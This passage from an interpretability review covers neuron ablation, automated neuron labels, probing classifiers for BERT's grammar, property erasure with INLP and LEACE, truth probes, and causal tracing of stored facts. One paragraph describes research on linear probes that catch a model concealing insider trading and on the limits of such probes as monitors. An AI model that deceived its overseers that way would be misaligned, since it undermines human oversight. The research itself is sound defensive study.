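### Whether selective neurons matter more

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested importance by ablation. They first measured how strongly each unit favoured one class of image:

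selectivity = (*μ*max − *μ*rest) / (*μ*max + *μ*rest).

Here *μ*max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and *μ*rest is its average for all other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that responds to a single class and 0 for one that responds equally to all. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured the increase in the network's test error.

Removing more selective units did not reliably do more damage to a network's performance. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Morcos and colleagues concluded that a network may not need highly selective units to perform well.

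Morcos and colleagues measured the damage from removing units across all classes at once, which could hide an effect on one class. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the test class by class in a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. Selectivity still predicted overall damage poorly, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it predicted the damage to the worst-affected class well.

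Picking the worst of 365 classes will turn up some large drops by chance, but chance would not explain why the affected classes matched what the units responded to, or why the gains in other classes were slight. A later experiment in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) showed the same specialisation in small groups. With the four most important of 512 units for ski resorts removed, accuracy at telling whether a scene was a ski resort fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing 20 units reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy over all classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

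Ablation cannot show whether a network had to learn selective units, because it removes them from a network that training has already adapted to their presence. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that redundancy between units may explain some of the conflicting results. To avoid these problems, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that the networks mostly did not need selectivity and sometimes performed better with less of it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity does matter during the first passes through the training data. These findings are compatible with the bed and waterfall results, because a trained network can depend on a unit even if another network could have learned the task without one like it.

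Leavitt and Morcos used single-neuron research as a case study in weak evidence. They argued that finding a selective neuron is a poor test of whether selectivity matters, and asked for predictions that could fail. For example, ablating a curve-selective neuron should reduce accuracy on images that contain curves, in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. If the network instead relies on directions that represent curves across many neurons, ablating one of those directions should reduce accuracy more than ablating any single neuron.

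### One neuron, several meanings

Naming neurons by their top examples also proved unreliable in language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave BERT more than 600,000 sentences from four datasets. For each sentence, they recorded one vector from the final layer and treated each of its 768 numbers as a neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

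Each set of top sentences suggests a clear meaning, and a researcher who used only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt it. To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for patterns in many sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences, so they were not simply imagining patterns. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions. Across the four datasets, a neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

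The illusion arises partly because the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different region for each dataset. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the top ten may share a topic even if sentences in general do not become closer to that topic further along the direction. Annotators also varied in how readily they found patterns, and unusual sentences kept reappearing among the top activations. The most unusual 1% of the Quora questions accounted for 48% of that dataset's top activations, though the illusion persisted when the researchers removed them.

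Some directions in BERT did have a stable meaning. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four datasets as the neuron's activation rose. Chance would produce far fewer such pairs. The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly are a poor way to find these directions because they show only one end of the activation range and may share several properties. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets.

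Bolukbasi and colleagues' result for random directions seems to conflict with the rotation test in *Network Dissection*, where random directions matched far fewer concepts than neurons did. But the two studies used different networks and different standards. *Network Dissection* required a match with a predefined concept across a whole dataset, while Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators could name any pattern they saw in ten sentences. The comparison therefore cannot show that neurons are more meaningful in image models than in language models.

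A neuron may also respond to several unrelated things within one dataset. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Olah and colleagues, describes one in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A single label for such a neuron is incomplete even if every top example fits it. *Network Dissection* could hide this problem, because it kept only each unit's best-matching concept.

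One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating the two, since a network with few features could also spread each one across several neurons. Researchers later responded to polysemantic neurons by looking for features in learned dictionaries of directions rather than in single neurons.

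### The case for curve detectors

The strongest evidence for meaningful neurons in this period concerned a modest concept. Cammarata and colleagues chose curves for their 2020 article *Curve Detectors* because researchers already accepted that early layers of image classifiers detect edges, and because artificial curves are easy to generate. They examined ten neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, each of which seemed to respond to curves in a particular orientation. *Zoom In* sets out seven lines of evidence for such neurons:

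| Evidence | Finding | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | Images adjusted to maximise the activation show curves | Curves cause the activation and don't merely accompany it |
| Dataset examples | Photographs that strongly activate the neuron contain such curves | The neuron responds to curves in ordinary images |
| Synthetic stimuli | Drawn curves activate the neuron | The response does not depend on the objects or backgrounds in one dataset |
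| Rotation | As a curve turns, one neuron stops responding and the neuron for the next orientation starts | The neurons form a family with a predictable division of labour |
| Incoming weights | The connections from earlier layers form a curve-detecting pattern | An algorithm can explain the response |
| Later use | Neurons for shapes such as circles take input from the curve detectors | Later layers use the information |
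| Hand-written weights | Artificial neurons built from the proposed algorithm behave similarly | The algorithm is enough to produce much of the behaviour |

These tests are valuable together because they can fail for different reasons. Photographs of curves might share some other property that the neuron responds to, but testing with a drawn curve rules out most of those properties. Reading the weights does not depend on a choice of examples, although a person could still see a pattern in them that isn't important.

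The last and most demanding test is to rebuild the neurons. In Cammarata, Goh and colleagues' *Curve Circuits* (2021), one researcher set the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand, without looking at the original network's weights. These neurons responded to synthetic curves much as the original ones did, but handled colours and textures less well. The proposed algorithm therefore explains the response to synthetic curves better than the response to photographs.

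This evidence comes much closer than a label does to showing that a component computes something by a stated algorithm. Establishing it for a handful of neurons took two long articles, even though the concept was one that researchers could define geometrically and draw at will. *Curve Detectors* acknowledges that not every neuron is meaningful.

### Labels written by a language model

Large language models have far too many neurons for this kind of study. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published a method for describing neurons automatically and applied it to about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what activated each neuron, then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so its quality could be measured without human judges. About 1,700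 neurons, or 0.6%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of these high-scoring labels. They interpreted each label as a claim that the neuron activates on all the text the label describes and on nothing else. Another language model, GPT-3.5, generated words and phrases that fitted each label and placed them in sentences, and the neurons activated on 64% of these examples. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron, and only 50% of it fitted the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday".

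The labels were far from arbitrary. Their F1 score, which combines the two error rates, was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for labels paired with random neurons. Huang and colleagues used a strict standard that counted any activation above zero. A high score under the original method meant only that the label explained most of the neuron's strongest activations.

But the original score could easily miss errors. It used ten excerpts per neuron, five containing its strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The error can affect the score only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of detecting the error is about 0.5%.

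Random sets of units posed a problem here, as they had for the sentiment neuron. When Huang and colleagues let a probe combine 16 neurons with similar labels, its F1 score rose to 0.73, but a probe on 16 random neurons reached 0.69. Information about the concepts was spread across many neurons, so choosing neurons by their labels improved the probe only slightly.

They tested causation with activation patching, on tasks such as completing "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one it has for 2000 should make the model answer 2001. Other tasks involved converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capitals. They ranked neurons by how well the relevant label scored and patched increasingly large groups. On most tasks, the labelled neurons affected the answers no more than random neurons did. Neurons with labels about numbers had more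 effect than random ones, but neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the concept had a much larger effect on every task.

Patching enough neurons did change the answers, so the test could detect an effect. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that correlated best with the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. That 20% still included hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. A neuron might have had that effect in a task they did not try, but each task in which it did not makes its label less credible as a causal claim.

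Some labels were also too vague to test properly. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to", and a label such as "pizza and related food items" might cover ingredients, Italian food in general or both. Huang and colleagues suggested that labels might work better in a more formal language, such as a programming language.

More recent work applies these scores to learned features instead of neurons. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), a study of how language models store facts, found that such features scored as more interpretable than neurons, both in selected groups and individually. High scores still need to be compared with a control baseline, because automatic labels can score well even on networks with random weights.

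## Probing classifiers and what BERT knows about grammar

In probing, researchers choose a concept, such as a word's part of speech, and look for it in a whole layer's activations, however many neurons the information is spread across. This reverses the order of neuron labelling, in which they start with a component and look for a concept that fits it. Grammar was a natural subject for probing because linguists had already labelled large collections of text by hand.

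### How a probe works

To probe a layer for part of speech, a researcher runs tagged sentences through the network and records the vector *h*ᵢ that the layer computes for each word. The network's own weights stay frozen. A linear probe turns each vector into a probability for every tag:

*p*(tag | *h*ᵢ) = softmax(*A* *h*ᵢ + *b*),

where softmax converts scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Training adjusts only *A* and *b*. A more powerful probe puts one or two layers of hidden units between the vector and the output.

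Alain and Bengio used linear probes in 2016 to compare the layers of image classifiers. In the same year, Adi and colleagues tested whether a classifier could recover a sentence's length, words and word order from its vector. Conneau and colleagues (2018) assembled ten such tests, ranging from sentence length to the tense of the main verb. Researchers took high accuracy to mean that the vectors encoded the property, which made it easy to say that the network "knew" it.

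Researchers disagreed about how powerful a probe should be. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes how some preferred linear probes because they wanted to find information that was easy to extract. Others added hidden units because a network might encode useful properties non-linearly.

### The pipeline claim

The best-known result of this method comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), which reported that BERT "represents the steps of the traditional NLP pipeline" and that the layers responsible for them come in the expected order. Older language software often performed these steps in sequence: it tagged parts of speech, parsed the sentence, found names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and decided which phrases referred to the same thing (coreference).

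"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" (2019) reports the results of probing BERT on eight labelling tasks. Each probe received only the vectors for the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT. One of the paper's two measures for assigning a task to layers is the task's centre of gravity. For this measure, the probe read a weighted average of all the layers and learned the weights during training. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights.

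For the other, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. The gain from layer *ℓ* is Δ(*ℓ*) = score with layers 0 to *ℓ* − score with layers 0 to *ℓ* − 1, and the task's expected layer is

*E* = Σ *ℓ* Δ(*ℓ*) / Σ Δ(*ℓ*), summing over layers 1 to *L*.

Suppose a probe scores 80 with layer 0 alone, then 90, 92, 92 and 94 as layers 1 to 4 are added one at a time. The gains are 10, 2, 0 and 2, so the expected layer is (10 + 4 + 0 + 8)/14, or about 1.6. Easy examples dominate this average, even though the probe needed layer 4 for the hardest ones.

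In the 24-layer version of BERT, part of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words (dependencies), semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer version gave the same general order. In the larger model, gains were usually largest in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to examples that a probe can classify correctly from shallow statistics. For some semantic tasks, the information was spread over nearly all the layers.

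Tenney and colleagues also followed individual sentences through BERT's layers. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes with access to only the early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. After the probe for semantic roles identified it as the thing being smoked, the place label changed to organisation, meaning the sports team. The researchers described this as BERT revising an earlier decision in light of later information. However, the probes show only the order in which their answers changed. To show that one answer depended on the other, the researchers would have had to alter the information about roles and see whether the label for "toronto" changed too.

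The paper warned that finding a pattern with a probe "does not tell us how it is used". A more basic doubt was whether the accuracy came from the network or from the probe.

### Random networks and random labels

Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared trained networks with networks that had random weights. Probes did surprisingly well on the random networks, and the trained networks had a clear advantage only when the probes had little training data. As with the untrained BERT described earlier, words could still be identified from the random networks' representations, so a probe with enough examples could learn which tag usually goes with each word.

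Hewitt and Liang kept the trained network and randomised the labels instead. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising the tag for each word. They called a probe selective if it did much better on the real tags than on the random ones. The table gives accuracies for the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model that preceded BERT.

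| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags but more than 21 points more accurate on meaningless ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the usual way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on, the larger probe was slightly less accurate on real grammar (92.3%) than on the random version (93.0%).

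Control tasks could also change which layer looked best. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that a probe can identify words more easily from the first layer, which helps it tag parts of speech whether or not the layer represents them. This weakens any claim that locates a grammatical property by comparing accuracies between layers.

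The control task is also flawed, because it assumes that success on random tags reflects only the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this assumption by running the control task on GPT-2 with both trained and random weights. A probe with hidden units reached 69.6% accuracy on random tags with the trained weights and 45.7% with the random weights. Training had evidently made word identity easier to read, so the control score also depends on the network. A small gap between accuracy on real and random tags is therefore a reason for caution about a probe, but it does not prove that the probe succeeded only by memorising.

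### The effort a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how hard a probe has to work. Imagine a sender who has the vectors and the tags, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The sender transmits the tags in blocks. For the first block, both parties have learned nothing and every tag costs the same. They then train identical probes on the tags sent so far and use them to compress the next block, and so on. The total length in bits is

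*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(tags in block *i* + 1 | their vectors),

where *K* is the number of possible tags, *t*₁ is the size of the first block, and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on blocks 1 to *i*. If the vectors make the tags easy to predict, the probe learns from few examples and the code is short. Voita and Titov also used a version that adds the cost of describing the probe's weights to the cost of the tags given the probe. It produced the following lengths for ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers.

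| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kilobits | 470 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 kilobits | 612 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags take a longer code. At layer 1, accuracy on the two differs by less than six points, while the code for the random tags is more than five times as long. Code length also varied less than accuracy when Voita and Titov changed the size of the probe, so researchers no longer had to search for a suitably selective one.

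Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the preference for weak probes altogether. If the aim is to find out how much information a vector *R* contains about a tag *T*, they argued, the quantity to estimate is the mutual information

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*) ≥ *H*(*T*) − *H*_q(*T* | *R*).

Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the tag, *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once the vector *R* is known, and *H*_q(*T* | *R*) is the average error of a probe *q*, measured as cross-entropy. A probe can only underestimate the information, so the probe with the lowest error gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and a vector that encodes the answer.

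The same framework has an uncomfortable consequence. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, and processing cannot add information, so BERT's vectors contain no more information about grammar than the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues wrote that this cast doubt on "whether probing makes sense as a scientific endeavour". They suggested measuring the gain over a control function *c* that keeps only the word's identity:

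gain = *I*(*T*; *R*) − *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*)).

For part of speech, the estimates showed a gain for BERT over the control in only five of eleven languages. For dependency labels, BERT did better than the control in all eleven, but by at most 12%. Most of the information a probe needs for these tasks is in the word itself.

The argument about information is correct, and it mainly shows that mutual information is the wrong measure of what a network has learned. An encrypted sentence contains all the grammatical information of the original, though encryption does not parse the sentence. A network may still do something valuable by putting the information into a form that later layers can use easily. Code length comes closer to measuring this, although only relative to a chosen family of probes. Neither measure can show that later layers use the information. In the three-unit network, for instance,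 the output did not depend on the *b* that a probe could read from *h*₃.

### Erasing a property

Ravichander and colleagues (2020) trained models on data where a property such as tense could not help with the task, and found that probes could still predict the property well above chance.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore removed properties from BERT's activations and measured the effect on its ability to predict words. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe for the property and deletes the directions the probe relies on from every vector. It then trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until probes do hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Each round deletes one direction per label, so 18 rounds with 41 dependency labels delete 738 directions.

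Deleting directions may worsen BERT's predictions regardless of what those directions encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted equal numbers of random directions. The table shows results for the final layer, where BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any deletion. This figure is high because BERT could see the words it had to predict in this version of the test.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
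|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase starts | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase ends | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could identify the end of a phrase 83.1% of the time, compared with 58.5% for always guessing the more common label. Deleting that information from the final layer left word-prediction accuracy at 94.3%, slightly above the original 94.0%. The prediction step therefore did not need this information, even though probes could decode it. BERT may still have used it in earlier layers. When the researchers hid the target words, deleting the same information from the final layer lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.2%.

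The drop to 7.1% for dependency labels is among the weakest results, although it looks the most dramatic. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 random directions leaves about 30 and already reduces accuracy to 12.3%. Only the remaining five points or so could be evidence that dependency labels matter, and with the target words hidden, both deletions left accuracy at 4.7%. The evidence for part of speech is much better. Deleting the 12 coarse tags lowered accuracy by about 28 points more than deleting random directions, and the errors were consistent with a loss of grammatical information. With target words hidden, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" in one sentence and "of" with "say" in another.

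Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from deletion (*p* = 0.871). This is weak evidence, because with only six properties a rank correlation must reach nearly 0.9 to be significant at the 5% level. The phrase-end result is stronger evidence, because one clear exception is enough to show that high probe accuracy does not imply that the model uses the property.

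Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had deleted more than the intended property. They gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered for most properties, but reached only 73.8% for dependency labels. Recovery shows that the labels are enough to restore accuracy, though the deletion may have removed other information too.

### A more precise eraser

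The obvious remedy was to delete less. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can beat constant guessing exactly when the average vector is the same for every label. An eraser therefore only has to make these averages equal. LEACE does so while changing the vectors as little as possible on average:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − mean of *x*).

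*W* rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* picks out the directions in which the averages for different labels differ after rescaling, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. For 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's vectors. INLP removed 360 and still left the tags partly readable.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment with both methods and with mean projection, a simpler eraser that also uses the average vectors. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after each deletion and, in brackets, after deleting an equal number of random directions. Accuracy before any deletion was again 94.1%.

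| Method | Dependency labels | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

In the new INLP run, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the directions for dependency labels or the 45 tags, so the earlier evidence for the 45 tags did not replicate. One likely reason is that the random control was too harsh. The directions that INLP finds overlap, while random directions hardly do, so deleting the same number of random directions removes more independent dimensions. In the version with hidden words, deleting 738 directions for dependency labels removed only 425 independent dimensions.

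LEACE gives a more believable result. BERT's word predictions do depend on dependency labels, but erasing them lowers accuracy by about 7 points, not the 87 measured with INLP. Erasing the 45 part-of-speech tags now has the largest effect, a drop of about 23 points. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reported only one run per experiment, and they did not repeat the tests for names and phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable. The finding that erasing phrase-end information does no damage therefore still rests on INLP, but a method that removes too much is unlikely to have produced that finding falsely.

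Because LEACE changes so little, Belrose and colleagues could erase part of speech from every layer of a language model at once. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the average prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older eraser raised it to 3.24, which is worse than predicting from word frequencies alone. Both results show that the model relies on part of speech, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the eraser. All these methods remove only linearly readable information, and they also remove anything of that kind that correlates with the labels. Researchers can also test whether a model uses information by pushing activations along a direction that a probe has found, as they later did with board positions in a network trained on Othello moves.

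### What remains of the pipeline

Tenney and colleagues' pipeline claim puts part of speech early in BERT, but Elazar and colleagues found that deleting it did the most damage at layer 11 of 12. Belrose and colleagues also found the largest effect at layer 11 when they erased it with LEACE. When the target words were hidden, however, Elazar and colleagues found that deletion did the most damage in and around layer 3 and at layer 12. The layer where a probe can first read a property need not be the layer where deleting it hurts most, so these results do not refute the pipeline claim as a claim about encoding, but they do count against reading it as a claim about when BERT carries out each step.

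Other studies questioned the order of encoding. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, probed a Dutch and a multilingual BERT and found that the information for a single task was spread over different layers. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the original results but traced part of the order to the length of text involved in each example. Grammatical links between distant words tend to need higher layers than links between neighbours, and the datasets for different tasks contain different mixtures of lengths.

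Differences in length can reverse a comparison. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than names within every range of lengths, but they appear to come later if the dependency examples are all long and the name examples are short. Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 different orders of seven tasks by varying the mixture of lengths. Some of these orders need artificial mixtures, but the original order also depended on the mixture in the datasets.

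Tenney and colleagues had judged the pipeline order by looking at their results, so Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested it statistically. The expected layer correlated very strongly with the order (*r* = 0.933, *p* = 0.0005), but the centre of gravity did not correlate significantly (*r* = 0.319, *p* = 0.44). They also argued that the expected layer is hard to interpret for tasks whose gains are spread over the whole network. For six of the eight tasks, the largest single gain came from layer 1, so a high expected layer can reflect widely scattered remaining gains rather than late processing. They called the evidence for a pipeline "at best, inconclusive", and equally compatible with grammar and meaning running in parallel through the layers.

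Niu and colleagues' own probe, GridLoc, learned which words and layers to attend to for each sentence. Over 20 random starting points and 30 rounds of training, surface properties such as sentence length were concentrated in lower layers, while grammar and meaning were almost impossible to separate by layer (*τ* = 0.134). But GridLoc treats attention weights as a guide to importance. Niu and colleagues cited papers by Serrano and Smith and by Wiegreffe and Pinter to support this, though the results in those papers support it less than the citation implies. GridLoc is therefore better evidence that the order is unstable than evidence about where the information is.

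The choice of probe can change the order in which properties appear across layers, even within one network. Using a probe with hidden units on GPT-2, Li and colleagues found an order much like the original, from part of speech up to coreference. A method that prompted GPT-2 to give the labels itself placed semantic roles lowest and part of speech highest. The safest remaining claim is that probes can read surface properties from lower layers than most other properties. The finer order depends on the examples, the measure and the probe.

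### Probes for truth

Grammar probes need labels, which is a problem for anyone who wants to learn something from a network that people do not already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without labels. They turned each yes–no question into two texts, *x*⁺ with the answer "yes" and *x*⁻ with the answer "no", and trained a probe *p* on the model's activations to minimise

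[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))².

The first term is small if the two probabilities sum to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second prevents the probe from assigning every statement a probability of 0.5. Across six models and ten datasets, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, and it stayed accurate when misleading prompts made a model answer wrongly.

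Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can satisfy this objective perfectly without detecting truth. Any property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether they mention an animal, can produce such a probe. In this example, the probe assigns 1 to *x*⁺ and 0 to *x*⁻ for questions that mention an animal, and the reverse for all others. A probe for truth achieves the same score, so the objective cannot distinguish the two.

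A linear probe is more constrained than the proof assumes, because it can find only what the network represents in a suitable direction. This constraint did not reliably lead probes to the truth in practice. When Farquhar and colleagues added an irrelevant word, "banana" or "shed", to the prompts at random, the probe often learned to detect the word. When they added a fictional character's opinion, the probe could learn that opinion instead of the right answer.

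Later work on detecting deception went back to labels and put more weight on testing probes in unfamiliar situations. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. With a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, though the researchers considered this too unreliable to be a robust defence. Such a warning system can work even if the model doesn't use the direction that the probe reads, but only if that direction keeps tracking deception in situations that the training examples did not cover.

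## Locating stored facts by activation patching

Erasing a property can show that a network depends on it, but not which components carry it to the output. Researchers began using activation patching to identify those components. The method's best-known use was to look for where a language model stores a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in.

### Direct and indirect effects

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) took its approach from medical statistics. A drug may affect a patient's health directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, which has its own effect. Causal mediation analysis separates the drug's effect through the aspirin from the rest of its effect. In a language model, a change to the input corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

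Vig and colleagues studied gender bias, which they measured as *y* = *P*(he) / *P*(she). After "The nurse said that", a model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so *y* was 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised *y* to 13.1. The total effect is the relative change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

To find a neuron's direct effect, the experimenter changes the input to "man" but keeps the neuron's activation from the "nurse" sentence. To find its indirect effect, the experimenter keeps "nurse" in the input but gives the neuron its activation from the "man" sentence, which is the same operation as activation patching. If this doubled *y* from 0.14 to 0.28, the neuron's indirect effect would be 1.

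Vig and colleagues found that patching 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as patching all of them. As a control, they tested a network with random weights. There, the total effect on sentences about professions was 0.12, compared with 112 in the trained network, and it was not concentrated in a few heads.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used the same operation, which they called an interchange intervention, to test whether a model follows a specific algorithm. Their BERT model judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance". An algorithm can solve the task by finding the relation between the two words and reversing it if the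 sentence contains "not". If BERT works this way, some vector holds the word relation. Replacing that vector with the corresponding vector from another example should reverse the answer exactly when the two examples have different word relations.

A probe could read the word relation from 34 of the 36 places that Geiger and colleagues examined, so probing did little to narrow down where BERT uses it. They chose the most promising place and made about seven million swaps, one for every pair of examples. They then searched for sets of examples in which every swap had the predicted result, and the largest they found contained 98 of the 2,678 examples. Swaps with random effects would almost never produce a set as large as 20, so the algorithm describes part of what BERT does. The search could have missed larger sets, and Geiger and colleagues claimed only a partial match between the algorithm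 and BERT.

### Three runs of the same sentence

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied patching to facts under the name causal tracing. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. For each fact, they ran the model in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The experimenter saves every activation.
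2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's word vectors, and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

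The indirect effect of the restored activation is

*P*(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − *P*(Seattle | noise).

Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows which activations can restore the right answer. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Activations near the end of the sentence had large effects, as expected just before the prediction. Surprisingly, there was also a second site at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring one activation in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points.

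Meng and colleagues then split each layer into attention heads and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. In a further test, they restored an activation in a low layer but kept the feed-forward outputs at that token corrupted. The restored activation then lost its effect, so it had been acting through the feed-forward parts above it.

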